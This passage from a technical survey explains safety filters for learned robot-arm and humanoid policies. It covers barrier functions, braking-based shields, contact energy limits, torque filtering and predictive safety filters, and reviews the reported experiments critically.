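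The safety proof requires that the limits are differentiable, that a solution exists within the motors' range, that no more limits are active at once than there are joints, and that the active limits do not constrain the same direction of motion. If the model's error is bounded, so is the violation. For example, if unmodeled drift moves a joint at up to 0.05 rad/s and the gain λ is 10 per second, the joint can settle at most 0.005 rad past its limit, which a designer can cover with a small margin.

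### ATACOM on pretrained policies

In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) added ATACOM to π0 without training the policy on filtered motions. They first adapted π0 to their Franka Research 3 arm with about 300 human demonstrations. The policy output joint velocities at 15 Hz, and the filter recomputed its correction at 60 Hz from the arm's current posture. The filter's limits covered the joints, the workspace and boxes around the obstacles. The researchers drew the obstacles' outlines themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the filter handles errors in object detection.

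In the easiest task, picking plastic fruit off a table, the unfiltered policy often drove the gripper into the table. The filter prevented these crashes and raised the success rate, because the impact no longer spoiled the gripper's alignment with the fruit. In two tasks with obstacles, the unfiltered policy often completed the task but knocked something over on the way. The filtered arm avoided the obstacles, but its success rates were slightly lower. On average, a successful run took 25 seconds with the filter and 23 without it. The largest delay was in picking up a tennis ball about 10 cm from a large box, which took 30 seconds instead of 23.

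Air hockey requires much faster motion. Tölle and colleagues trained Octo, an open-source generalist policy, to hit a puck into a goal with a seven-joint KUKA arm. Octo commanded the mallet's velocity in the plane of the table, inverse kinematics converted this to joint velocities, and ATACOM corrected them. The limits required the mallet to stay at the height of the table surface and the wrist to stay above it. The 500 training demonstrations were safe, but the unfiltered policy still violated the limits at every stage of training tested. With ATACOM, the policy stayed within the limits and scored about as often as it did without the filter.

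These results come from 500 simulated episodes. An earlier short paper, *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025), describes a similar comparison as a test on the physical robot and reports that the unfiltered policy also scored less often. The filter prevented violations in both papers, but its benefit to scoring is uncertain. The researchers also ran the filtered policy on the real arm, where it respected the limits and played reasonably well despite differences from the simulation.

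### Keeping a stop available

Both the barrier program and ATACOM rely on there being a safe command at each moment. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2022) presents a method that guarantees one by always keeping a tested way for the robot to stop.

Every 0.1 seconds, the neural network outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each joint. The software maps each number to an acceleration within the range that respects the joint's limits on position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). It then adds a braking motion that brings the arm to a standstill, and simulates both motions in a physics engine. If the simulation shows no collision or excessive torque, the robot executes the next 0.1 seconds of the network's motion. Otherwise, it follows the braking motion that passed the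 previous check. Because the robot starts from a standstill and moves only when it has a verified way to stop, it always has a safe next action.

The method prevented all collisions in 900 simulated episodes for each configuration. In one test, the two arms of the humanoid robot ARMAR-6 had to reach as many target points as possible in eight seconds:

| Network | Targets reached | Episodes with a collision | Steps replaced by braking |
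|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested without the filter | 18.57 | 64.8% | – |
| Trained without it, tested with it | 14.86 | 0% | 23.0% |
| Trained and tested with it | 16.08 | 0% | 9.1% |

Scoring the network in training on the commanded positions instead of the measured ones raised the number of targets to 17.60.

Simulation also lets a filter on joint motion check torque, because the physics engine can calculate the torque a motion will require, given the links' inertias. Kiemel and Kröger lowered the torque limits of an industrial arm by 40%. With collision checks alone, the arm exceeded these limits in 52.3% of episodes. Adding the torque check eliminated the violations, and the number of targets reached fell only from 8.90 to 8.20. For two arms sharing a workspace, violations fell from 84.3% of episodes to zero, but the number of targets reached dropped from 8.43 to 6.18.

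The method can be too slow for real-time control. Eight seconds of motion took up to 1.59 seconds to compute for one industrial arm with both checks, but 12.88 seconds for a simulated humanoid with four arms. The method worked on a real KUKA arm. After the researchers rotated a monitor into the arm's path and updated the obstacle model, the arm braked before reaching it, although the network had been trained with the monitor in another position.

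### Stopping before a person arrives

Kiemel and Kröger's method assumes that obstacles don't move on their own. A stop that is safe now may not be safe if a person can reach the arm before it comes to rest. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) therefore check each stop against every place a person could be by the time the arm stops.

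The policy chooses a new target for the joint angles every 200 ms, and the shield runs every 4 ms. At each check, the shield takes a short piece of the intended trajectory and appends a failsafe trajectory, which brakes to a full stop along the same path. It then computes the space that the robot could sweep through and the space that the person could reach before the robot stops, assuming that no part of the person's body moves faster than 2 m/s. Both spaces consist of capsules (cylinders with rounded ends), which are quick to test for overlap. If the two spaces don't overlap at any point in that time, the robot executes the intended piece. If they do, it follows the last failsafe trajectory that passed the check. One check takes 0.5 ms on average.

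With the braking limits in the experiments, a joint moving at its top speed of 2 rad/s needs about 0.23 seconds to stop. A person's hand could move 45 cm in that time, so the arm must start braking when the hand is at least that far away. The filter guarantees only that the robot will be stationary when contact occurs, because no filter can stop a person from walking into a resting arm.

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with recorded human movements. When targets were random, the unshielded policy hit the moving person in about 20% of episodes and the shielded policy never did. Both reached about 65% of their targets. In another test, the person blocked the shortest path to the target. The shielded policy learned to go around the person. The unshielded policy never learned to reach the target because collisions kept ending its episodes early, and it still collided in about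 a quarter of episodes late in training.

### Contact below the injury limit

Stopping for every possible contact slows close collaboration. The 2024 final draft of the revised robot safety standard ISO 10218-2 also allows contact with a moving robot if the force, pressure or energy stays below set limits. This approach is called power and force limiting. In the alternative, speed and separation monitoring, the robot stops before a person can reach it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) extends the 2022 shield into SARA shield, which permits contact within such limits.

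The permitted energy depends on the part of the body, the shape of the tool and whether the person can move away. A hand trapped between the arm and a table is in more danger than one the arm can push aside. For a sharp-edged tool touching a hand, Thumm and colleagues allow 0.02 J if the hand could be trapped and 0.375 J if it is free. In one of their tests, the arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kg at the point of contact, so these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.10 and 0.42 m/s. For the face, the limit never exceeds 0.11 J.

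SARA shield therefore checks whether each possible contact could clamp a body part. It rules this out if the gap between the link and the table is wider than the body part, or if every point of the link is moving away from the surface. It makes the same check for gaps between two robot links. If it can't rule out clamping, it applies the stricter limit. The robot continues its intended motion only if its energy is below the applicable limit wherever contact is possible. Otherwise, it brakes.

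To measure the gain in speed, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks at a table and simulated a robot making pick-and-place motions in the same space. They compared how much of its motion the robot completed, relative to running at full speed without protection:

| Rule, with a blunt tool | Motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
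| Stop before any possible contact, as in the 2022 shield | 59.2% |
| Energy limits, with every contact treated as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The 0.25 m/s rule comes from the draft standard, which treats contact below this speed as safe in a reduced-speed mode. Thumm and colleagues object that heavy robots can exceed the force limits even at that speed, and that sharp tools can injure people. In their test, a real six-joint Schunk arm completed 93.7% of the unprotected motion with SARA shield and 55.9% with the older rule.

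The arm also struck a certified force sensor with four tool shapes, using settings for five parts of the body. The force never exceeded the limit in five measurements of each combination. This is stronger evidence than most filters have, but the arm followed prescribed motions rather than a learned policy. The method needs reliable tracking of the person and a model of every surface that could trap them. It doesn't account for the energy of a person who strikes the arm, and it needs a separate reaction to limit the sustained force after the first impact.

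### Shortening the action

Stopping is less useful when a policy has to work among objects it could easily hit. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a small region of safe joint positions around the current posture and shortens the action to fit inside it.

The region is a polytope, a shape bounded by flat faces, in the seven-dimensional space of joint angles. The software starts with a box containing every posture the arm could reach in one step. In the main experiment, each joint could move by up to 0.015 rad per step. The software draws 1,024 random postures from the box, adds some around the intended motion, and checks them for collisions in a simulator. For postures that collide, it searches back towards the current motion for the last safe point and cuts off everything beyond that point with a flat face. It then samples again from what remains, and stops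 when a statistical test indicates with 99.5% confidence that less than 2% of the polytope is in collision, or after 12 rounds.

X-Safe then scales the action along its own direction:

a_safe = (d_P / d_A) a

Here d_P is the distance from the current posture to the edge of the polytope in that direction, and d_A is the distance to the edge of the original box. If d_P is 0.006 rad and d_A is 0.015 rad, the ratio d_P/d_A is 0.4, and a step of 0.010 rad becomes 0.004 rad. A step of 0.005 rad shrinks to 0.002 rad, even though it was already safe. The arm therefore slows down as it approaches an obstacle, without changing the direction of its joint motion. The software corrects the actions in a chunk in order, starting each correction from the posture that the previous action would reach.

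If the test doesn't pass in time, the arm moves towards the center of the largest ball that fits inside the polytope, which takes it away from nearby obstacles. In simulation, the arm used this fallback in only 4% of steps, but replacing it with a stop reduced task success from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

The guarantee limits how much of the polytope is unsafe, which is weaker than guaranteeing that at most 2% of actions collide. The unsafe share equals the risk of an action only if the policy picks actions evenly from the whole polytope, and a policy that keeps heading for an obstacle may not. Beaudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable, and they add the samples around the intended motion partly to account for policies that violate it. Their formula for the minimum number of samples gives about 2,100, twice the number they list, if its logarithm is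 natural, as is usual in such formulas.

X-Safe was compared with RAIL (reachability-aided imitation learning), which computes where the arm could go using a simplified model and corrects the policy's actions by optimization. In 200 simulated episodes, a Franka arm had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin and drop it into another. The actions came from a diffusion policy, which generates them by gradually refining random numbers.

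| Policy | Task success | Time steps in collision | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3% | 31.3% | 911 |
| With RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 1,245 |
| With X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 1,057 |

The paper's text gives X-Safe's collision rate as 0.02%, but this is probably a slip, because 0.02% is the standard error listed beside the 0.04% rate. Either rate is far below 2%. X-Safe changed the action in 54.2% of steps and RAIL in 22.5%, but X-Safe's corrections reduced success less. Many of them only slow the arm down, while RAIL intervenes only when the proposed sequence would lead to a collision.

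On a real seven-joint xArm7, the researchers ran another policy 25 times in each of three settings. Without an obstacle, it succeeded in 64% of runs. With a cylinder in its usual path, it succeeded in 52% and hit the cylinder every time, sometimes only lightly. With the cylinder there and X-Safe on, it succeeded in 44% and never hit the cylinder. With only 25 runs per setting, the difference between 52% and 44% could easily be chance, and the true collision rate with X-Safe could still be as high as about 11% per run. In another 20 runs, a camera estimated the cylinder's position, the software enlarged the modelled cylinder by 2 mm to allow for error, and the arm avoided the real one every time.

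X-Safe can keep the arm away from an obstacle, but it doesn't plan a path around it. The remaining failures came from a livelock, in which the arm keeps moving but makes no progress. Near the cylinder, the fallback repeatedly moved the arm away and the policy moved it back. Successful runs took 96.6 seconds on average, compared with 53.7 for the unfiltered policy.

### Following the command

All of these methods choose a safe position, velocity or trajectory and rely on the low-level controller to follow it. Morton and Pavone's program treats the commanded joint velocity as the actual one, and Thumm and Althoff assume in their proof that the arm follows its trajectory exactly. SARA shield allows for tracking error up to a known bound by enlarging the space it assumes the robot could occupy. Kiemel and Kröger use a safety distance of 1 cm. In their hardest test, the actual gap shrank to 0.19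 cm, partly because the software checked commanded rather than actual positions and partly because it checked them only 100 times a second.

A joint-velocity filter assumes that the arm tracks the commanded velocities, which is harder during fast motions. Morton and Pavone simulated an arm that was meant to move its hand repeatedly at high speed along a straight line leading out of the safe region. With a filter on joint velocity, the hand stayed in the region but left the line, because the motors lacked the torque to reach the commanded velocities in time. They advise against highly dynamic motions on arms that accept only velocity commands.

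## Filtering joint torques

A torque filter runs after the low-level controller and changes the commands that go to the motors, so it doesn't have to assume that the arm will follow a commanded velocity. With a model of the arm's masses and inertias, it can solve the equation of motion for the acceleration that a set of torques will cause:

q̈ = M⁻¹(τ − c − g)

Besides limiting torque and commanded force directly, the filter can therefore account for how hard the joints can brake. A velocity filter can't do this strictly because, as *Kinematic Control of Redundant Robots* (2022) notes, acceleration limits can act only as soft constraints under velocity control.

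Morton and Pavone give compliance as another reason to filter torques. A compliant arm is designed to give way when someone pushes it. It then departs from its commanded velocity, so a proof that assumes exact tracking no longer applies.

The policy can still output hand or joint commands, but the filter needs an accurate dynamics model and a high update rate. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) says that a filter running at about 1,000 Hz very closely matches the continuous-time theory, while one running at about 50 Hz can noticeably violate limits or chatter near them.

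### A barrier on position and velocity

For position limits, which have relative degree 2 under torque control, the filter uses a higher-order barrier that combines h with its rate of change:

h₂ = ḣ + γ₁h

Because h₂ contains the velocity, the torque appears in its first derivative, and the ordinary condition ḣ₂ ≥ −γ₂h₂ works. Written out in terms of h, it is

ḧ + (γ₁ + γ₂)ḣ + γ₁γ₂h ≥ 0

The proof uses the argument for relative degree 1 twice. If h₂ starts at zero or above, the condition keeps it there. And h₂ ≥ 0 means ḣ ≥ −γ₁h, which is the barrier condition for h itself, so h can't become negative either.

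Both functions must be non-negative at the start. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) stresses that the guarantee covers only the states where both conditions hold, a smaller set than the states where h ≥ 0. For a joint with h = q_max − q, the condition h₂ ≥ 0 means q̇ ≤ γ₁(q_max − q), the same cap that a velocity filter with gain γ₁ applies. With a gain of 10 per second, the cap is 1 rad/s when the joint is 0.1 rad from its stop. A joint moving towards the stop at 1.5 rad/s from that distance is outside the guarantee, even though it is still within its position limit.

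For this joint, the higher-order condition becomes a cap on acceleration:

q̈ ≤ −(γ₁ + γ₂)q̇ + γ₁γ₂(q_max − q)

Suppose both gains are 10 per second and the remaining angle is 0.1 rad. A joint at rest may accelerate towards the stop at up to 10 rad/s². If it is already moving towards the stop at 0.5 rad/s, it may keep its speed but not increase it, and at 1 rad/s it must brake at 10 rad/s² or more. If the joint follows the cap exactly, the remaining angle approaches zero without crossing it.

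Substituting the equation of motion for q̈ makes the condition linear in the torques, so the filter is still a QP. However, a limit on one joint now constrains all seven torques, because M⁻¹ links the joints. For example, a torque at the shoulder also accelerates the elbow. Collision limits need more computation, since ḧ includes the second derivatives of the distance with respect to the joint angles.

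### Stopping in time

The barrier may require an acceleration that the motors cannot produce. When a joint is 0.1 rad from its limit, a velocity filter with a gain of 10 lets it move at 1 rad/s. This cap falls as the joint nears the limit, and the joint must brake at 10 rad/s² to stay under it. Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a). If the joint can brake at only 4 rad/s², the figure that Franka Robotics uses for joint 4 in its speed-limit formula, it needs 1²/(2 × 4) = 0.125 rad to stop. Even if it brakes fully from this point, it passes the limit at 0.45 rad/s and overshoots by 0.025 rad.

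A higher-order barrier with both gains at 10 doesn't prevent this, because it also requires 10 rad/s² of braking in this state. The QP then has no solution if it includes the true torque limits. Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, found this weakness in most earlier methods for limits of relative degree 2 or more. The safety proofs for those methods hold for any choice of gains only if the available command is unlimited.

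One fix is to lower the gain γ₁. Within the set that the proof covers, the higher-order barrier never requires more braking than γ₁q̇. The joint's rated speed is 2.62 rad/s, so a gain of 4/2.62, or about 1.5 per second, keeps the required braking within 4 rad/s² at every permitted speed. But this gain slows the joint. The speed cap is below the rated speed within 1.7 rad of the stop, which is more than half of joint 4's range, and is only 0.15 rad/s at 0.1 rad from the stop.

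A barrier built from the stopping distance is less restrictive. With the sign convention used here, Breeden and Panagou's version is

H = h − ḣ²/(2a) while the joint approaches the limit, and H = h otherwise

When H ≥ 0, the joint can still stop within the remaining angle. With 0.1 rad left, the joint can move at up to √(2 × 4 × 0.1) = 0.89 rad/s, almost six times the speed allowed by the lower gain. H depends on velocity, so it has relative degree 1, and the ordinary barrier condition is enough. At H = 0, the condition requires a deceleration of exactly a, which the motors can supply.

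A higher-order barrier gives the same cap if √(2ah) replaces γ₁h. The functions in such a barrier may be nonlinear, and *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) derives a version with a square root, but applies the root to h₂.

Franka Robotics' formula is the stopping-distance rule with a margin. For joint 4, it subtracts 0.35 rad/s from the square root, so the joint comes to rest about 0.016 rad before its limit. Applied to this joint, the rules compare as follows:

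| Rule | Speed permitted at 0.1 rad | Distance at which the cap falls below 2.62 rad/s | Most braking required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 10 | 1.00 rad/s | 0.26 rad | 26.2 rad/s² |
| Gain of 1.5 | 0.15 rad/s | 1.7 rad | 4.0 rad/s² |
| Stopping distance at 4 rad/s² | 0.89 rad/s | 0.86 rad | 4.0 rad/s² |
| Franka Robotics' formula | 0.54 rad/s | 1.1 rad | 3.5 rad/s² |

### Braking ability is not constant

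Breeden and Panagou's formula needs a deceleration that the system can achieve in every safe state. An arm's achievable deceleration depends on its posture, load and direction of motion. A joint with 12 Nm of available torque, an inertia of 1 kg·m² and a gravity load of 4 Nm can brake an upward motion at 16 rad/s², because gravity helps, but a downward motion at only 8 rad/s². A filter that uses one value for both directions must use 8 rad/s². Breeden and Panagou acknowledge that their constant can be too cautious where braking ability varies a lot.

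How hard a joint can brake also depends on its speed. The voltage an electric motor needs rises with its speed and current, so a fast-moving joint may not have enough voltage left for full braking current. *VRA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that braking is weak at first and strengthens as the joint slows, so a constant deceleration can't describe it. In tests on a wheel-legged robot, accelerations that met the position and speed limits but exceeded the available voltage made the robot vibrate or fail its task near those limits. Restricting accelerations to what the voltage allowed made the motion more stable. This restriction doesn't guarantee safety by itself, but it corrects the braking estimate that a guarantee relies on.

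The stopping-distance idea also works for a whole arm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control*, count a state as safe if the arm could brake every joint as hard as possible and come to rest without hitting itself or an obstacle. For obstacles, their barrier is the smallest clearance along this braking motion. That clearance depends on both position and velocity, so the filter doesn't need the second derivatives that a higher-order barrier on distance requires.

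In simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared their controller with an earlier one that used higher-order barriers. With all constraints on, theirs ran at 155 Hz, compared with 66 Hz for the earlier controller, and scored more than 90% lower on a measure of jerkiness. It also checked the whole arm for obstacles, while the earlier controller checked only the last three links. Each condition had only five runs, and the commands came from a hand-designed motion rule instead of a learned policy.

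They also pushed a real Franka arm towards an obstacle by hand, and the arm resisted and stopped before contact. The method assumes an accurate dynamics model and fixed deceleration limits. For self-collisions it relies on a neural network that classified 99.27% of test states correctly, so the guarantee can fail where the network is wrong.

### Measuring the change in acceleration

Morton and Pavone call their framework OSCBF (operational space control barrier functions), because it protects the arm while tracking a task in operational space, the space of the hand's position and orientation. The torque version has the same hand and posture tasks as the velocity version, but spring-and-damper rules express them as accelerations, ν̇ for the hand and q̈_post for the joints. The software converts both into torques:

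τ_nom = JᵀΛν̇ + NᵀMq̈_post + c + g

Here Λ is the arm's inertia as felt at the hand, and Nᵀ removes the part of the posture torque that would accelerate the hand. The last two terms compensate for centrifugal, Coriolis and gravity forces. The filter then solves

minimize ‖W_j M⁻¹Nᵀ(τ − τ_nom)‖² + ‖W_o J M⁻¹(τ − τ_nom)‖²
subject to a higher-order barrier for each position limit, and τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

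The inverse mass matrix M⁻¹ converts a change in torque into a change in joint acceleration, so the two terms are the acceleration counterparts of those in the velocity program. A simpler cost, ‖τ − τ_nom‖², would penalize a 1 Nm change equally at the shoulder and the wrist. Suppose the shoulder joint moves an inertia of 2 kg·m² and is 70 cm from the hand, while the wrist joint moves 0.02 kg·m² and is 10 cm from the hand. Ignoring the coupling between the joints, a 1 Nm change at the shoulder changes the hand's acceleration by 0.35 m/s², and the same change at the wrist changes it by 5 m/s². Morton and Pavone argue that the cost should reflect the task, which concerns motion, and that torque reflects the task less directly.

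The same program can limit the force that the hand is commanded to exert:

F_min ≤ J̄ᵀ(τ − c − g) ≤ F_max

J̄ᵀ converts joint torques into a force and moment at the hand. If the nominal torques would press on a table with 50 N and the limit is 20 N, the filter reduces the torques until the commanded force is 20 N. This limits the force of a sustained push but not of an impact, which also depends on the hand's speed, the arm's inertia and the stiffness of the surface. A robot working near people therefore also needs a limit on speed or energy. Morton and Pavone give the formula for the force limit but don't include it in their experiments.

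Their measured rates show how much filtering torques costs in computing time. These are averages on a small desktop computer:

| Limits enforced | Barriers | Velocity filter | Torque filter without centrifugal and Coriolis forces | Torque filter with full dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand stays in a box | 6 | 22.49 kHz | 15.12 kHz | 3.54 kHz |
| Whole-arm collision avoidance | 21 | 5.92 kHz | 4.92 kHz | 2.60 kHz |
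| All limits together | 168 | 3.21 kHz | 3.13 kHz | 1.89 kHz |

With 168 barriers, filtering torques is almost as fast as filtering velocities. Computing centrifugal and Coriolis forces takes much longer, but even with them the program averages about 0.53 ms, fast enough for a 1,000 Hz interface. Morton and Pavone suggest leaving these forces out when the arm moves slowly. In a cluttered scene, the torque filter maintained 1,000 Hz with more than 400 barriers.

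To test safety, Morton and colleagues steered a simulated Franka arm towards every kind of limit, and none of the 168 barriers became negative. In a separate test of fast motion, the torque filter also kept the hand on its line, which their velocity filter had failed to do. All of this evidence comes from simulation. In later work on a real humanoid, they list delays, sensor noise and errors in the dynamics model as the main differences from simulation.

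The torque limits also weaken the proof. Morton and Pavone acknowledge that adding them to the program voids the guarantee unless the barriers already account for those limits, which higher-order barriers with fixed gains don't do. They set both gains to 10 in every experiment, which would require 10 rad/s² of braking from the joint in the earlier example. They advise starting with gains of 1 and raising them until fast motions almost reach the torque limits. This is a sensible way to tune the filter, but it covers only the motions the designer tries.

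### Correcting for errors in the model

An error in the dynamics model can prevent a filter from braking a joint. Suppose a joint with an inertia of 1 kg·m² is lowering a horizontal link, and the filter commands a torque that should brake it at 4 rad/s². The hand holds a 1 kg object 50 cm from the joint, which the model doesn't include. The object adds 4.9 Nm of load and 0.25 kg·m² of inertia, so the joint speeds up at 0.7 rad/s² instead of slowing down, until the barrier constraint requires more torque.

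*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou et al., 2026) therefore combines a torque filter with a disturbance observer. The observer compares the arm's measured motion with the motion the model predicts, and attributes the difference to an unknown torque, which covers outside forces, friction and errors in the modelled masses. The filter, Acc-CBF-QP, searches for safe joint accelerations and converts them into torques using the equation of motion, corrected by the observer's estimate.

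The estimate lags behind sudden changes, so some error remains. Muraccioli and colleagues show that if this error is bounded, the constraint violation is bounded too. For example, if the error changes a joint's acceleration by at most 2 rad/s² and both gains of the position barrier are 10, the joint can settle at most 2/(10 × 10) = 0.02 rad past its limit. The bound holds only while the QP has a solution.

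The policies in their tests output target joint angles q_RL, which a spring-and-damper controller turns into torques:

τ_RL = K_p(q_RL − q) − K_d q̇

The filter can use either of two objectives. TorqueTask minimizes the change in torque, ‖τ − τ_RL‖², and FDTask (for forward dynamics) minimizes the resulting change in joint acceleration, ‖M⁻¹(τ − τ_RL)‖². When no limit is active, both leave the policy's torques unchanged.

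### Results on an arm and a humanoid

Muraccioli and colleagues tested the filter on a Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm, using a publicly available reaching policy trained without safety limits. The policy ran at 100 Hz and the filter at 1,000 Hz. When the arm moved between two targets 20 cm apart, well within its limits, they found no significant difference between the filtered and unfiltered paths. They then changed the reference posture to one the policy had not seen in training. Without the filter, joint 4 exceeded its limit and the arm shut down. The filter kept the arm within all its limits with either cost function. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single scenario on an arm whose manufacturer supplies a good model.

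The Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints, was a harder test. The manufacturer's model differed from the real robot's mass by more than 8 kg, over 10% of its weight, and the corrected model was still imperfect. The walking policy had already learned to respect joint position and torque limits during training. Each version walked for about a minute, and the researchers counted violations per second across all joints:

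| Limit | Policy alone | With TorqueTask | With FDTask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint velocity | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Total violations fell by 92% with TorqueTask, but 97% of this reduction was in torque violations, which clipping each torque at its limit would also have prevented. Despite the barrier on joint velocity, velocity violations fell by only about a quarter with TorqueTask and rose by a quarter with FDTask. Muraccioli and colleagues suggest that the observer's delay when a foot strikes the ground contributed to the remaining violations. In simulation, where the model was accurate, both versions of the filter eliminated all violations.

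A simulated stress test is better evidence that the barriers do more than clipping. The researchers commanded a high walking speed in 200 trials and ended a trial if the robot fell or seriously violated a limit. With clipped torques, the robot still violated joint and collision limits, and it lasted a median of 2.59 seconds. The filter raised the median to 2.96 seconds with FDTask and 3.10 seconds with TorqueTask, and every trial ended in a fall instead of a violation. The filter didn't make the robot better at walking, though, since an unfiltered policy that was allowed to violate limits stayed up for about as long.

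On uneven ground, the QP had no solution in about 5% of cases with TorqueTask and 11% with FDTask. The software then either damped the joints or temporarily returned to the clipped policy. Neither fallback preserves the guarantee, and the choice between them made no significant difference to how long the robot stayed upright.

The results also complicate Morton and Pavone's advice to measure changes in acceleration, because doing so has an advantage only if the model is accurate. FDTask changed the policy's accelerations 14.3% less than TorqueTask in simulation, but only 0.9% less on the real robot, because its objective uses the model's imperfect mass matrix. On the real robot, TorqueTask changed the torques 79% less than FDTask. The experiment doesn't settle which objective is better for manipulation, because FDTask measures joint accelerations and walking has no hand-tracking task.

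Computing time was not the obstacle. A complete cycle took about 0.35 ms on the H1, where the robot's interface limited the controller to 400 Hz. That interface also accepts only joint positions, so the software had to find the position that would make the robot's own controller produce the safe torque τ*:

q_cmd = q + K_p⁻¹(τ* + K_d q̇)

The conversion is exact only if the joint's position and velocity haven't changed by the time the command takes effect.

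Morton and colleagues compared filtering torques with filtering the reference motion on another humanoid, the Unitree G1. Its policy follows a reference motion, so a filter can change either the reference before the policy or the torques after it. They ran 100 simulated trials in which the robot swung its hand down at a table. With the policy TWIST2 and no filter, the hand was past the safety limit in 20.6% of frames. Filtering the reference reduced this to 12.6%, because the policy overshot the safe motion. Filtering the torques reduced it to 0.28%, and using both filters reduced it to 0.05%. On the real robot, the torque filter alone allowed small violations during fast motion, which Morton and colleagues attribute to model error. Adding the reference filter prevented them.

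### Which limits each action space can enforce

Morton and Pavone classify limits for filters on joint velocities and torques, but the same reasoning extends to end-effector commands. A limit on the hand's velocity then bounds the command directly, and limits on the hand's position or its distance from an obstacle have degree 1. The remaining limits depend on the elbow's motion or the torques, both of which the low-level controller determines after the filter runs.

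| Limit | Filter on end-effector velocity | Filter on joint velocity | Filter on joint torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | Not enforceable | Barrier, degree 1 | Barrier, degree 2 |
| Joint velocity | Not enforceable | Direct constraint | Barrier, degree 1 |
| Joint torque | Not enforceable | Not enforceable | Direct constraint |
| End-effector position | Barrier, degree 1 | Barrier, degree 1 | Barrier, degree 2 |
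| End-effector velocity | Direct constraint | Direct constraint | Barrier, degree 1 |
| End-effector force (commanded) | Not enforceable | Not enforceable | Direct constraint |
| Collision | Barrier, degree 1, for the hand and held objects only | Barrier, degree 1 | Barrier, degree 2 |
| Singularity | Not enforceable | Barrier, degree 1 | Barrier, degree 2 |

The end-effector column is for a filter that has no model of the joints. On a six-joint arm away from singularities, the Jacobian is square and invertible, so each hand velocity corresponds to exactly one set of joint velocities, q̇ = J⁻¹ν. A filter that measures the joint angles and computes J from them could then enforce every limit that a joint-velocity filter can.

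## Model predictive filters and when they run fast enough

A barrier filter chooses each command based on the robot's current state. This works if the barrier accounts for what the robot will have to do later, as the stopping-distance barrier does for a single joint. Such a barrier is much harder to write down for seven coupled joints among obstacles. If the check is too simple, the filter can let through a command that leads to a state from which no command is safe.

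Suppose a joint is 0.1 rad from its position limit, moving towards it at 0.8 rad/s, and can speed up or brake at no more than 4 rad/s². The policy commands full acceleration towards the limit for the next 50 milliseconds. The joint would end that step 0.055 rad from the limit, so a filter that checks only the next position would allow the command. But the joint would be moving at 1 rad/s and would need 0.125 rad to stop. Even at full braking, it would pass the limit at about 0.75 rad/s.

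Model predictive control (MPC) avoids this by planning. It uses a model of the robot to optimize a sequence of future commands, applies the first one, and repeats the calculation from the newly measured state. Ordinary MPC also optimizes for the task, whereas a predictive safety filter leaves the task to the policy and uses the same method to check that a safe sequence of commands can follow the policy's next command.

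### From one command to a safe plan

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, set out the filter in a general form. At each step, it solves

minimize ‖u₀ − u_nom‖
subject to x₀ = the measured state,
x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i), x_i ∈ X and u_i ∈ U for i = 0, …, N − 1,
and x_N ∈ S

Here f is the model, X is the set of states within all limits, U is the set of commands the motors can carry out, and N is the horizon, the number of steps in the plan. S is the terminal safe set, a set of states from which a known backup controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. For an arm, S could contain the states in which the arm is at rest and clear of obstacles, and the backup controller would hold it still.

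The objective penalizes only changes to the first command. The rest of the plan only has to prove that a safe continuation exists, so it doesn't have to be useful for the task. If the policy's command allows such a continuation, the filter leaves the command unchanged.

In the joint example, suppose that the acceleration is constant within each 50-millisecond step and that the plan must stop the joint without reversing it. The filter then replaces the requested acceleration of 4 rad/s² with braking at 2 rad/s². The plan continues with three steps of braking at 4 rad/s² and one at 2 rad/s², which brings the joint to rest exactly at its limit. If the braking in the first step were any weaker, no such plan could stop the joint in time. A stopping-distance barrier could also protect this joint, but someone has to derive it. The predictive filter needs only a model, the limits and a terminal set,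 and the designer can add obstacles or more joints to the same optimization problem.

### Why a safe plan leads to another

Suppose the filter has found a plan u₀, …, u_(N−1) that takes the robot through the states x₀, …, x_N. The robot executes u₀. If the model is exact, the robot is now in x₁, and the remaining commands u₁, …, u_(N−1) still lead through safe states to S. Adding one command from the backup controller makes the plan N steps long again. If that controller keeps the robot inside S, the extended plan satisfies every constraint, so the new optimization has at least one solution. The same argument applies at every step, so a robot that starts with a safe plan always has one. This property is called recursive feasibility.

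Wabersich and Zeilinger assume slightly less about the backup controller, which must keep the robot within its limits but may let it leave S. The extended plan can then violate the last constraint, so the full problem may have no solution. If so, their algorithm shortens the horizon by one step and solves again, which must succeed because the remainder of the old plan is a solution. If the horizon reaches zero, the robot is in S and the backup controller takes over.

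If the solver doesn't return a new solution in time, the robot can execute the next command of the stored plan. A barrier filter can't provide this fallback because it computes only one command at a time. However, the stored plan is safe only for the obstacle positions the filter used to compute it.

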